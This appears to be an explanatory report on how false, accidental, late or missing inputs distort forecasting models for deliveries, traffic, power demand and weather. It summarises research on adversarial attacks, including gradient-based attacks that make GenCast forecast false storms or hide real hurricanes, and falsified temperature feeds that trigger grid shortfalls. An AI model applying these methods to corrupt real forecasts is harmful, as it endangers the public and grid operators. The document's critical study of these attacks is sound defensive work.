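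In a week with daily orders of 280, 290, 300, 300, 300, 310 and 320, the mean is 300 and the standard deviation is 12. If one of the 300s is falsely recorded as 400, the mean rises to 314 and the standard deviation to 37. A model whose scaled output is "one standard deviation above the mean" would then forecast 351 orders instead of 312. In practice the scaled output would change too, because every scaled input has changed. In a linear model without a constant term, dividing the inputs by the standard deviation and multiplying the output by it cancel out, so only the shift in the mean affects the forecast.

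Dividing by a recent maximum has a similar effect. The false reading of 400 replaces 320 as the week's maximum, which lowers every genuine scaled count by a fifth. A genuine count of 300, for example, becomes 0.75 instead of 0.94.

Despite the false count, the median of that week stays at 300, and the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, stays at 10. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) illustrates the same contrast between a skewed mean and a stable median, and *NoRIN* cites an analysis in which robust substitutes like these avoided catastrophic failures on data with many extreme values. Another remedy is to compress extreme values with the arcsinh function, which grows slowly for large inputs. *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applies it after normalisation, when an outlier has already distorted the mean and the standard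 deviation, so the protection is partial.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of RevIN. The benchmark adds eight kinds of simulated fault to the input history of four real datasets, which cover air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and motorway traffic. The values to be forecast are left unchanged, so any extra error comes from the faulty input. RevIN made forecasts from clean data more accurate on the transformer and traffic sets, but on all four sets it raised the average error under the worst fault, both in absolute terms and relative to the error on clean data.

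### Quiet streets and neighbouring roads

Each reading in an average of n readings has a weight of 1/n, so a false one changes the average more when there are fewer genuine ones. One false crossing time of 20 minutes raises the average from two minutes to 2.9 when there are 20 genuine phones on the road, to 5.6 when there are four, and to 11 when there is one. With no genuine phones, the average is the false 20 minutes. A median does not help on a street with one genuine and one false phone, because it is also 11 minutes.

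Forecasts for deliveries late at night and in outlying districts are therefore the easiest to distort, by accident or on purpose. Models that can rely more on past data and neighbouring roads when traffic is thin, as Uber's DeepETT can, are less vulnerable to false readings. For example, if the server counted the road's usual two minutes as ten extra readings, the average with one genuine and one false phone reading would be 3.5 minutes instead of 11.

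A graph neural network, which represents roads as connected points, also spreads errors because it calculates each road's forecast partly from its neighbours' data. Suppose every road has four neighbours, and the model gives half the weight to a road's own travel time and an eighth to each neighbour's. An error of 1.64 minutes on one road becomes 0.82 minutes there and about 0.2 minutes on each of its four neighbours. The total error is the same, but roads with accurate data now have wrong forecasts. A second round of averaging would spread the error to those roads' neighbours. Real networks learn their weights and do not simply average, so they may shrink or enlarge an error.

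Where false readings fall in the data can matter as much as how many there are. *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that estimates the queue at a traffic light by fitting a straight line to vehicles' arrival times and travel times. Errors in the data for vehicles at the head or tail of the queue changed the estimate much more than errors for those in the middle, because points near the ends of a fitted line have the most effect on its slope. With five evenly spaced arrivals, adding ten seconds to the last vehicle's travel time tilts the line, while adding ten seconds to the middle vehicle's raises the whole line by two seconds without changing its slope. Random errors had little effect in this study, unlike errors that the researchers optimised with full knowledge of the model.

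### When a small error changes a decision

Some forecasts matter only when they cross a threshold. Suppose the courier manager opens an extra shift whenever the forecast exceeds 350 orders. The false count on Tuesday raises Wednesday's forecast from 300 to 360, so the manager calls in couriers who aren't needed. The errors of 36 and 40 orders in the other forecasts don't affect staffing. On a day when correct data would give a forecast of 345, however, an upward error of six orders would be enough to open the shift.

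A routing engine switches couriers to a second road when its estimate for the first road exceeds its estimate for the second. If the second road takes three minutes, the engine diverts couriers when it uses the false average of 3.64 minutes for the first road, but not when it uses the speed-based estimate of 2.18 minutes. Each diverted courier loses one minute, whether the false estimate was 3.1 minutes or 30. A large forecast error can therefore do little harm, and a small one can do a lot.

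Ke and Avella Medina extend their measure to hypothesis tests, calculating what share of the data would have to change to reverse a test's result. Wang and colleagues simulated traffic lights that used the falsified queue estimates. Total delay rose by 8% in medium traffic and 15% in heavy traffic, but did not change in light traffic because no queue formed.

### Linear models, trees and neural networks

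A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, so a false excess of 1,000 orders adds ten times as much error to the forecast as an excess of 100, and the error has no upper limit. But engineers can read the weights and calculate the error in advance, as in the order example.

A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines many decision trees, each of which compares the inputs with fixed cut-off values. One tree might forecast 310 orders if the previous day had at most 350, and 390 otherwise. If the true count was 300, a false reading of 349 changes nothing, while a reading of 351 or 5,000 adds 80 orders to the forecast. With many trees, the single jump becomes a series of smaller steps, but the forecast still stops changing once the count passes the highest cut-off. Trees therefore limit the error an absurd value can cause, but a plausible false value just beyond a cut-off can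 cause as large an error. This conclusion follows from how trees work, not from tests, since neither Windmann and colleagues nor *TS-Fault*, the other large benchmark of faulty inputs, tested tree ensembles.

A neural network's sensitivity to one reading is harder to summarise, because it can depend on all the other readings. A Lipschitz bound can limit this sensitivity. It is a constant K such that a change of size d in the data changes the forecast by at most K times d. Wang and colleagues recommend checking for such a bound when designing a traffic model, but K may be large, and their own falsified data still shifted the forecasts of models that had a bound.

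*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models on energy, electricity and weather data. Brief faults, such as a spike with slightly wrong timing, raised the median error by at most 18% for any model. Persistent faults had far larger effects. When the recent history contained a false change in trend and level and was missing blocks of readings, the median increase in squared error was 9% for the LSTM and about 87,000% for TimesFM. For TimesFM, this means a typical error about 30 times larger.

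An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a series step by step and keeps a running summary. TimesFM is a foundation model that was trained on many other series and is used here without further fitting. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's summary dilutes a fault, while foundation models rely on learned patterns that the fault has destroyed.

The gap may be less important for a delivery service than it looks in this test. The faults were very large. Averaged over all of them, the typical error of a simple forecast that repeats the last reading grew about tenfold. The true future also never followed the false change, so a model that hardly responds to recent readings was bound to score well. Such a model might also be slow to respond to a real change. On clean data, the LSTM ranked only 14th of the 21 models.

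The milder faults in the benchmark by Windmann and colleagues produced much smaller differences in the same direction. On the transformer data, the worst fault raised squared error by 6% for a GRU (another recurrent network), 25% for the linear model DLinear and 45% for the foundation model Chronos-2. DLinear was still more accurate than the GRU during its worst fault, with an error of 0.55 against 0.71, because its error before the fault was much lower. A company choosing a model should therefore compare the errors during a fault as well as the percentage increases.

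### Accidental errors in values

The same arithmetic applies when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose 20 couriers each cross a segment in two minutes, and another takes 20 minutes because of a long pickup. If that courier's phone sends this true record twice after a poor connection, the average travel time is again 3.64 minutes, as with the two false phones. If the ordering system sends a third of Tuesday's 300 orders twice, it records 400, and the later forecasts are again wrong by 60, 36 and 40 orders.

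Default zeros, which some software writes when it has no value, can do more damage. If an outage turns Tuesday's 300 orders into zero, Wednesday's forecast falls from 300 to 120 and the next Tuesday's to 180. For travel-time estimates, the direction of the error depends on which field contains the zero. Two zero speeds among 22 readings raise the speed-based estimate to 2.2 minutes, whereas two zero travel times lower the time-based average to 1.8 minutes.

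A change of units multiplies every reading by a constant. If an update makes a phone send speeds in metres per second while the server still reads them as kilometres per hour, 30 km/h arrives as 8.3, and a two-minute crossing is forecast to take 7.2 minutes. Windmann and colleagues test a related fault, which multiplies some inputs by a factor as low as 0.25. Because they centre the data first, their fault shrinks the ups and downs without moving the average, whereas a change of units would move both. In forecasts of the transformer's oil temperature, this fault multiplied DLinear's squared error by 6.2 over six hours and by 1.8 over 96 hours. The error rose by nearly the same amount in both cases, 0.09 and 0.08, so the ratio was higher for the six-hour forecast mainly because its error on clean data is much smaller.

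Unlike a person with two false phones, a faulty update can affect many devices at once. If it affects two of 22 phones, the average travel time rises to 2.5 minutes and the median stays at two. If it affects 12, most readings are false and the median rises to 7.2 minutes.

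## How small can a false input be and still change a forecast?

A false input can be smaller than ordinary measurement error and still change a forecast completely, at least in the laboratory. Researchers have made an AI weather model forecast violent storms over cities by adding errors much smaller than those its input normally contains. They could do this because they knew how the model worked internally and could adjust millions of input values together. Under conditions closer to those a real attacker would face, false inputs often raise the forecast error by only a few percent. All of these experiments are evasion attacks.

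### Searching for the worst change

To find out how small a harmful change can be, researchers set a limit on its size and search for the change that does the most damage within that limit. Suppose x is the model's input, f(x) is its forecast, and y is the value that later turns out to be true. The researchers look for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximise error(f(x + δ), y), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

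Researchers choose both the limit ε on the size of a change to the input and how to measure that size. One common rule caps the change to each value, for example at 10% of that value. Another caps the average change over all values, which allows large changes to a few values if the rest barely change.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong forecast would instead bring f(x + δ) as close as possible to a chosen target. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set the target 10% above the true future values. On electricity consumption data, its attack cut the average distance between the target and the forecasts of PatchTST, a neural forecasting model, from 0.247 to 0.154 in normalised units.

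In a white-box attack, the researchers can calculate the gradient, which measures how sensitive the error is to each input. They move every input slightly in the direction that increases the error, scale back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat. The studies below use ten to a thousand rounds.

In a black-box attack, researchers cannot compute the gradient directly from the model. If they can query the model, they can estimate the gradient by raising one input slightly, then lowering it slightly, and comparing the two forecasts. This takes two queries per input in every round. Alternatively, they can train a substitute model on similar data, attack the substitute, and feed the same false input to the real model. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that a change designed for one model also misleads another.

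No search of this kind is sure to find the worst change, so the smallest harmful change found so far is only an upper limit on the smallest one that exists.

### Optimised changes and random noise

Suppose a server averages the crossing times of 100 phones, and an attacker can falsify each time by up to six seconds. If the attacker adds six seconds to all of them, the average rises by six seconds. If each phone instead has a random error of six seconds in either direction, most of the errors cancel and the average typically moves by 0.6 seconds. With n equally weighted inputs, the coordinated change has √n times the effect of the random one. GenCast uses about five million values to describe the atmosphere at one moment. With that many equally weighted inputs, the factor would be more than 2,000.

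Real models do not weight their inputs equally, but the same reasoning explains why sensor noise can barely change a model's forecast while a coordinated change of the same size can change it a lot. A successful attack is therefore poor evidence that ordinary sensor noise will cause similar errors.

Published comparisons of deliberate changes and random noise are not always fair. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a white-box attack on FourCastNet, an AI weather model from 2022. The researchers altered the starting temperatures so that the forecast for the next day resembled conditions four days after that. Their change was 0.57 times the total size of random noise that FourCastNet was known to tolerate. A version limited to South America was 0.11 times the size of the noise.

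However, the noise altered all 20 of the model's weather variables over the whole globe, while the attack altered only the temperature near the ground. The attack's change to each value works out to about two and a half times the size of the noise in the global version and twice the size in the South American version. The evidence that FourCastNet tolerates noise comes from its developers, who averaged the forecasts from many noisy inputs, which cancels much of the deviation.

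The South American version did not fully work either. It changed the region's forecast, but the temperatures still differed from the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model dilutes a local change by mixing in information from neighbouring regions.

### False storms in GenCast

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) is the most thorough study of this kind. It targets GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. GenCast takes as input two snapshots of the global atmosphere, 12 hours apart. To forecast the next snapshot, it starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the two earlier snapshots. It then uses the new snapshot as an input for the one after that. Because the starting noise is random, each run gives a slightly different forecast, so forecasters run the model several times.

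Calculating a gradient through all of these steps would take too much computing, so Imgrund and colleagues approximated each forecast with two noise-removal steps and ran 50 rounds of adjustment. This approximation is their main technical advance. Without it and their other improvements to the search, the attack shifted the rain forecast only 18% as much.

The researchers drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and picked a random time in 2022 for each. For every place, they tried to create a false forecast of extreme wind, heat and rain by altering the snapshots from two days earlier. A forecast counted as extreme if it differed from the seasonal average by more than a threshold derived from the 99th percentile of the largest yearly deviations.

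Imgrund and colleagues based their limit on the changes on an estimate of what one satellite could do. About 100 weather satellites supply data to ECMWF, so on average each accounts for more than 1% of the total observation error. They set the limit well below that, allowing the noise to rise by at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error (the difference between a short earlier forecast and the finished analysis). They also required the changes to each variable to average zero, so the attack could not simply warm the whole planet.

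| Forecast | Noise increase needed for a false extreme | Chance of detection at that level | Average shift at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 3.07% | 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 2.96% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 0.20% | 221 mm |

The attack needed somewhat more noise in places farther from the equator but still stayed within the limit. Within the same limit, neither of two older attacks on diffusion models could produce a false extreme of wind or rain, and only one could produce a false extreme of temperature.

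The same method could hide real disasters. Imgrund and colleagues altered the input from two and a half days before the peak of each of three historical events. The model then forecast that Cyclone Amphan, which struck India and Bangladesh in 2020, would drop its rain over the sea and weaken before it reached land. The forecast track of Hurricane Katrina no longer led to New Orleans. The attack on the 2006 European heatwave cooled the forecast too much, to 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. A forecaster would probably question temperatures that low during a heatwave, but an attacker could avoid this problem by aiming for a smaller change.

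### How large were the false changes?

The attack in this study can alter every value on the grid. The abstract reports a change to "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", but this percentage is the increase in noise, not the share of readings altered.

The false changes may also be larger than 0.25% of the background error. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so a 0.25% rise in total noise requires added errors of √(1.0025² − 1), or about 7% of the background error. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran a version of the attack with the limit from the original code, which they give as 0.07 in normalised units. This match suggests 7% is the right reading. If the short forecast is typically wrong by 1 °C, false changes of 7% would average about 0.07 °C, not 0.0025 °C.

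Even 0.07 °C is tiny compared with ordinary errors, but the limit applies to the global average, so local changes can be larger. An attack concentrated on 1% of the grid could make changes ten times as large there, or 0.7 °C in this example.

### Would anyone notice?

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a weather centre could detect the attack from the extra noise. They used a chi-square test, which checks whether the variance of the data is higher than it should be. They assumed that the defender knows the natural variance exactly, which favoured the defender because no real weather centre does. The test still caught at most 3.1% of these attacks. It caught more than 95% of attacks made with the two older methods, except for one method's attacks on temperature, of which it caught 46%. The team concluded that statistical detection is not a viable defence.

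That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The rates apply to the smallest changes that produced an extreme forecast, and an attack at the full 0.25% limit would be easier to detect. The test also measures only the amount of noise, not its pattern, although an optimised change has one.

Ueyama and colleagues applied the attack to 219 real cases of extreme rain from 2022 to try to remove the rain from the forecast. Although they restricted the attack to temperature and wind in one of the two snapshots, it cut the forecast rain by 95% on average. But the changes were largest high in the atmosphere, whereas heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. In some cases the rain vanished without any increase in neighbouring areas, which is physically unrealistic.

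The team then fed the altered input to GraphCast, another AI weather model. The forecast rain decreased in examples from India and Brazil, but not by enough in one from Japan. Ueyama and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits flaws in GenCast rather than the real sensitivity of the weather. They have an interest in this comparison because they propose a rival method meant to look more natural. Neither team ran the altered data through a traditional physics-based model. That test would be valuable because the atmosphere is itself sensitive to small changes, so some of them would alter any good forecast.

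### From the grid back to the satellite

The attack on GenCast is white-box, meaning that the attacker has access to the model's parameters. This is plausible because Google has published GenCast's parameters, and the developers of many other leading weather models have published theirs. If a weather service kept its model secret, an outsider would need a black-box attack, which relies only on the model's forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries, a low number for such an attack, would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours.

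A more serious gap is that the attack edits the finished analysis, while a satellite operator controls only raw measurements. The analysis gives temperature, wind and other values at many heights for every grid point, and the weather centre produces it by checking the measurements and putting them through data assimilation. To carry out the attack, the operator would need false measurements that produce exactly the right pattern on the grid after this processing. Imgrund and colleagues calculate the pattern but not the measurements.

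They reply that their noise limit is conservative. That limit concerns the amount of noise a satellite could add, and a satellite that can add enough may still be unable to add it in the required pattern. They also reply that future AI models may take raw observations directly, which would let an attacker optimise the measurements themselves. This is a good reason to repeat the study on such models.

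The search starts from the finished analysis, but a real attacker would have to send false measurements before that analysis exists. The attacker would need to predict the analysis accurately or find a change that works for many similar states of the atmosphere. Because weather centres issue new forecasts throughout the day, the attacker would also have to keep up the deception until someone acted on it. Imgrund and colleagues note that this could make the attack harder, but that errors carried over from one analysis to the next could also help the attacker.

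The study is therefore strong evidence of a weakness in GenCast, and much weaker evidence that someone with one satellite could exploit it.

### One false value per reading

Many attack tests give the same reading different false values in different forecasts, a flaw specific to forecasting. If a model uses the last 96 hourly readings, each reading is part of the input to 96 consecutive forecasts, but most researchers calculate a separate false input for every forecast. The reading for 18:00 might then be 10% too high in one forecast's input and 10% too low in the next. A real meter sends one value for 18:00, so an attacker would have to rewrite the stored data repeatedly to give each forecast a different one, which would be harder to do and easier to notice.

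Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require each reading to have the same false value in every input window that contains it. Their attack adds up the gradients from all the forecasts that use a reading, then adjusts the reading in the direction that increases the forecasts' combined error. No reading may change by more than 10% of its true value.

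Attacks change forecasts much less when they must use the same false value for a reading in every window that contains it. On road traffic data from California, several standard attacks raised the squared error of TimesNet, a neural forecasting model, by between 60% and 105% when they could use a different false value in each window, but by only 1% to 4% when limited to one value per reading. The drop is partly due to a crude conversion, in which Su and colleagues picked one of the calculated values at random for each reading. Their own attack, which they designed for one value per reading, raised the error by 15%, a better estimate of what an attacker under this limit could do.

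The table gives the results of their attack on four neural models, averaged for each kind of data. In the last column, the attacker designs the false readings using one of the other models.

| Data | Rise in squared error, white-box | Rise in squared error, substitute model |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity consumption | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 9.5% | 2.1% |

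A 9.5% rise in squared error makes the typical error only about 5% larger. For a travel-time forecast that is usually wrong by two minutes, that would add six seconds. Results for individual models and datasets differed widely from the averages. The white-box attack raised the squared error of one model, iTransformer, by 56% on electricity consumption. SegRNN's traffic forecasts became slightly more accurate when it was given false readings designed for the other three models.

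These tests still give the attacker more access and information than a real one would have. The attack alters readings from every sensor at every hour. To choose a false value for Monday at 18:00, it uses forecasts made up to four days later and their true outcomes, some of which are not known until almost eight days after the reading. An attacker working in real time would have to guess those forecasts and outcomes, and would probably do less damage.

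### Choosing the moment

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, designed a real-time attack that alters the input at fewer than 10% of time steps. They tested it on one-step-ahead forecasts of household electricity use, with one-minute readings from a public household data set and from 25 houses in the Austin, Texas, area. The white-box attack also uses a prediction interval, the range that should contain the next value with a set probability. It alters the input only when this range is unusually wide compared with the recent past.

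At the moments the attack chose, the error was up to 2.42 times as large as under a comparison attack that did not choose its moments. A wide interval usually marks a moment that is hard to forecast, although the paper describes it as a sign of high confidence. The error at such moments would therefore be above average even with correct readings. The paper does not report what that error would have been, so the 2.42 figure does not show how much the attack increased the model's normal error.

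The results suggest that much of the error came from something other than the false readings. With the simplest method on the Austin data, tripling the size of the false changes raised the error by only 12% under the selective attack, compared with 64% under the comparison attack. If false values had caused most of the error at the selected moments, larger ones should have raised it much more.

Timing could still matter to an attacker, because many of the selected moments fell during peak demand, when a forecast error can cost a grid operator more. A detector of unusual inputs also performed worse against the selective attack in every test, partly because it flagged many genuine readings as false.

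### Electricity demand and the power grid

The best-known early attack on electricity forecasts changed the temperatures but not the demand readings. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) point out that grid operators often get weather forecasts from outside services. Someone who falsified such a feed could influence the demand forecast without breaking into the operator's systems.

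Chen and colleagues trained three neural networks on Swiss electricity demand and weather forecasts for Swiss cities. With correct temperatures, the demand forecasts were wrong by 1.5% to 1.7% on average. When the temperatures were wrong by at most 4 °F (2.2 °C), the average error rose to between 9% and 13%. At some hours, a false change of 1 °F moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts. Swiss demand was usually between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts.

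Chen and colleagues call these attacks black-box, but they assume an attacker with considerable knowledge or access. In one version, the attacker knew what kind of network the operator used and trained a substitute on the same data. In the other, the attacker could query the operator's model with any temperatures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a substitute trained on less or different data could be less effective. Querying the model is realistic if the operator buys its forecasts from an online service open to other customers, but less so if the operator runs a private model.

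These errors are much larger than those in newer tests by Su and colleagues, where 10% changes to electricity readings raised the typical error by about 12%. The two studies differ in their data, their models and the inputs they falsify, so the gap has no single explanation. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues optimise the temperatures for each forecast separately, and their method allows an hour to have different false temperatures in successive forecasts.

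They also simulated how the wrong forecasts would affect a small power system with seven generators. One day ahead, the operator uses the forecast to decide which generators to run. The next day, the operator can only adjust those generators' output to match the real demand.

When the forecast was too high, the operator started generators it didn't need. Small temperature changes added little to the cost, but larger ones sometimes added the cost of four or five hours of normal operation, at about $72,000 an hour. Forecasts that were too low did more harm. The operator kept a 3% reserve, or 270 megawatts when forecast demand was 9,000 megawatts, but the false temperatures could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. Over 70 simulated days, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 days with the substitute attack and on 22 with the query attack. On at least 60 days, the running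 generators could not adjust their output as fast as demand changed.

The simulation has no imports, updated forecasts or generators that can start at short notice, so it probably exaggerates the danger. But it also leaves out the limits of transmission lines, which may have the opposite effect. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) included those limits in two standard test grids in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*. They report a high probability of power cuts in a grid with 14 connection points, and that local attacks affected the whole system in a grid with 118.

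### What an outsider could control

In most of these experiments, the attacker controls a whole class of inputs, such as every temperature or every road sensor. Few outsiders have such access. Suppose 20 genuine phones cross a road segment in two minutes each, and one attacker's phone reports a time 10% too long. The average rises by about 0.6 seconds. If the attacker could inflate all 21 reported times by 10%, the average would rise by 12 seconds.

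The attacker with one phone would also struggle to find a better strategy by trial and error. An app that shows arrival times in whole minutes will rarely reveal a change of 0.6 seconds. If the server averages over five minutes, each attempt takes minutes to show its full effect, and by then the real traffic has changed. A false jam made with many fake phones, like the one on Waze, needs no optimisation, but its readings are far from the true ones.

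People who run or break into a shared source of data, such as a weather feed or a company's feature store, come closest to laboratory conditions because they can make small, coordinated changes to many values at once. To do this effectively, they would still need the forecasting model or a good substitute for it. They can get the model itself if the company uses a publicly available one without changing it.

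## What do late, missing or frozen readings do to a forecast?

Late, missing or frozen readings can make a forecast wrong even if every reading is true. The forecast may describe conditions that have already passed. This does little harm while conditions are steady, because old readings are still roughly right, but the error grows when traffic or demand changes. Delay can also keep the slowest trips and deliveries out of the recent data, which makes the forecast too optimistic.

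### Event time and arrival time

Suppose a courier's phone crosses a road segment at 18:02 but has no signal until 18:09. The server can file the crossing under either time. Apache Flink is a widely used program for processing continuous streams of records. Its guide *Streaming Analytics* distinguishes event time, when something happened, from processing time, when the software handles the record. It warns that hourly figures based on processing time reflect the records handled in that hour, not the events that occurred in it. If the server filed the 18:02 crossing by arrival time, it would count towards the average for 18:05 to 18:10, and a jam that had already cleared could look current. If a network fault delays records from many phones, the whole backlog could enter one average.

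True readings in the wrong order can also make a ship appear to move in impossible ways. The AIS messages that ships broadcast do not include a precise time, so the receiving stations add one when a message arrives, and the stations' clocks are not synchronised. *Online Event Recognition from Moving Vessel Trajectories* (Patroumpas, Alevizos and colleagues, 2016) describes a ship that appeared to jump back 270 metres in five seconds, a speed of 105 knots, because a message arrived late. The software in the paper discards positions that imply such jumps, abrupt turns or conflicting times, and these made up as much as 20% of the raw data. Discarding them loses little information, because a ship soon sends another position. Losing a delivery's completion record would matter more, because each delivery produces only one.

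### Deciding when to stop waiting

A server that groups readings by event time needs a rule for when to calculate each average. Stream-processing programs use a watermark, a time up to which they treat the data as complete. A simple watermark stays a fixed delay behind the newest event time received. With a one-minute delay, the server would publish the average for 18:00 to 18:05 once it received a reading from 18:06. The crossing that arrives at 18:09 is then too late, and Apache Flink drops it by default. Engineers can choose to accept late readings and recalculate the average, but customers may already have ordered based on the first estimate.

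Akidau, Begoli and colleagues (2021), in *Watermarks in Stream Processing Systems*, give the exact condition. If reading i has event time e(i) and arrives at time p(i), a watermark w must satisfy

w(p(i)) < e(i) for every reading i.

In other words, no reading may arrive with an event time at or before the current watermark. The watermark must also never move backwards and must keep advancing without limit. A "perfect" watermark always meets the first condition, while a "heuristic" one may not. In the example, the watermark was heuristic because it had already passed 18:05 when the 18:02 crossing arrived. A travel-time service can hardly avoid using a heuristic watermark, since a phone may be without signal for any length of time.

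Waiting longer catches more late readings but makes every average older. Waiting ten minutes would catch the 18:02 crossing, but the newest average would always be at least ten minutes old. *Real-time Event Joining in Practice With Kafka and Flink* (2024) notes that watermarks help only with slight delays.

Watermarks also help engineers tell a real fall in orders from a delay in the order records. Akidau and colleagues explain that the software can wait to check for a fall until the watermark has passed the end of the period. Apache Flink produces no result for a time window with no readings, so the model may keep using the previous average unless engineers handle this case separately.

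### The slowest deliveries come in last

A watermark deals with records of events that have already happened, but a delivery time does not exist until the courier arrives. Suppose customers placed ten orders half an hour ago. Six have arrived, after 25 minutes on average, and the other four will take 45 minutes each. The average will rise from 25 to 33 minutes once all ten have arrived.

The delay biases the average consistently in one direction, and more data does not remove this error. With 1,000 orders in the same proportions, the 600 completed ones would still average 25 minutes. If all ten deliveries had finished and the server had lost four records at random, the average of the remaining six would typically miss the true 33 minutes by about three minutes in either direction. That error is noise, and it would shrink as the number of orders grew.

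The bias appears when conditions get worse. On a normal evening, all ten orders might arrive within half an hour, and their average would be correct. If a storm slows four of them, the average of the completed orders stays at 25 minutes. The only early sign is that four orders are still open, and a forecast based on completed deliveries misses it for another 15 minutes, until the slow ones arrive. Road data has the same problem, because a phone stuck in a new jam produces no crossing time until it gets out.

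The service can reduce the bias by including the open orders. Each has already taken 30 minutes, so the ten orders must average at least (6 × 25 + 4 × 30) / 10 = 27 minutes. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with unfinished durations, routinely uses such partial information. But the order statuses must be correct. If a courier has handed over a meal and the phone has not yet reported it, the server treats the delivery as still open, and the predicted delivery time becomes too long.

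### Stale features and frozen sensors

A model can also receive a complete feature too late. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) describes a feature as a copy of a source that keeps changing after the copy is made. If the latest count in the courier service's database is still Monday's 300 orders, but Tuesday's true count was 400, Wednesday's forecast is 60 orders too low. If Tuesday's count was also 300, the delay doesn't change the forecast.

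The paper proposes a budget for each feature that limits how old its value may be. It proves that some features can never meet their budget, however the system handles late values. For example, a pipeline that always takes seven minutes cannot supply a feature with a five-minute limit. The paper's measurements come from synthetic data, so they do not show how much stale features harm a real service.

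Stale data can go unnoticed for a long time. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes a mobile app whose recommendation models used features about each user. The software that calculated these features had not run successfully for weeks, and the organisation found out only because the models became less accurate. These faults are hard to spot because some features, such as fixed facts about a user, are not supposed to change.

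A frozen sensor, which keeps repeating its last value, is even harder to notice. Suppose a road sensor sticks at 50 km/h at 15:00. Its records carry the current time, so they pass a freshness check, and 50 km/h is an ordinary speed for that road. The forecast is still fine five minutes later, but by 17:30 traffic has slowed to 20 km/h, and a five-kilometre trip that takes 15 minutes is forecast to take six. The repeated value also hides the trend, so a model that extrapolates recent changes will forecast no change.

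In the Google Maps tests, using historical speeds instead of live ones raised the error by about 13% for trips starting immediately. The increase would presumably be larger during an unexpected jam.

### Complete history, incomplete present

Stored data is usually more complete than live data. By Sunday night, when the courier service retrains its models, most of the week's late records have arrived. Suppose the server normally has only 90% of the last five minutes' orders when it makes a forecast. In the training data, 100 orders in five minutes mean a normal evening and 110 mean a busy one. On a busy evening, the live model receives a count of 99 and forecasts normal demand. It will underestimate demand every evening, but tests on the stored data won't show this error.

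One remedy is to rebuild the training data as it stood when each forecast was due. *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* (2025) describes this for a model that predicts which ads lead to purchases. Some of its features reached the live system one to two days late. Each upload also replaced or added values without promptly deleting old ones, so outdated values stayed in use. These problems most affected features that covered short periods and changed a lot from day to day.

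The delays and outdated values both made the features in training differ from those in live use, which hurt the model's accuracy. To correct for the delays, the engineers prepared training sets with features two, three or four days old, then chose for each feature the delay that best matched the live system. To correct for the outdated values, they began recording exactly what the live model received. This improved accuracy but needed more computing resources and slowed development.

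Training a model on data with the same delay as the live data works only while that delay stays constant. If records that are usually two minutes late arrive ten minutes late during a storm, the live data no longer resembles the training data.

### What gap filling assumes

Many models need a value for every time step, so engineers have to fill the gaps. Each method of filling them depends on an assumption about the missing readings.

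| Method | Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Enter zero | No record means that nothing happened | The connection fails while orders continue |
| Repeat the last reading | Nothing has changed since | A jam forms during the gap |
| Use the usual value for that hour | Today is an ordinary day | A holiday or a storm |
| Draw a straight line between the readings on either side | The change was steady | A ship turns twice during the gap |
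| Kalman filter, which projects recent motion forward and corrects it when a new reading arrives | Movement follows a known model, such as constant speed | A ship stops suddenly |
| Gaussian process, which estimates a curve through the known readings | Values close together in time are similar | A sudden jump |

These methods also usually assume that the gap is unrelated to the missing values. That assumption fails if a crowd overloads the mobile network while it is blocking the roads, or if a ship's crew switches off the transmitter to hide where the ship is going. The readings before and after such a gap are a poor guide to what happened during it.

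The straight-line method also needs the reading after the gap, which is not yet available if the gap is still open when a forecast is due. Engineers can fill gaps in old data this way, but a model trained on that data may depend on better inputs than it will receive in live use.

### Gaps in vessel data

Ship-tracking data often has gaps. Chang and Kim (2026), in *Robust vessel trajectory prediction under long missing gaps*, studied three days of AIS data from 293 vessels near New Orleans, arranged in one-minute steps. About 33% of the positions were missing. The median gap lasted one minute, and about a tenth of the gaps lasted five minutes or more.

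Chang and Kim filled the gaps in four ways, then used 30 minutes of positions to forecast the next 30. A standard transformer, a neural network that in this test treated filled positions like real ones, had an average error of about 610 metres when a Kalman filter filled the gaps and 990 metres when a Gaussian process did. Chang and Kim's own model reduces the influence that filled positions in the same gap have on each other, by an amount that depends mainly on the length of the gap and the distance to the nearest real reading. Its error stayed between about 470 and 500 metres with all four methods. These figures use the best of 20 forecasts for each track, so a single forecast would be less accurate.

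The special treatment of filled positions explains only part of this advantage. In a test with one of the four filling methods, removing this treatment raised the model's error by about 11%, but the model was still much more accurate than the standard transformer.

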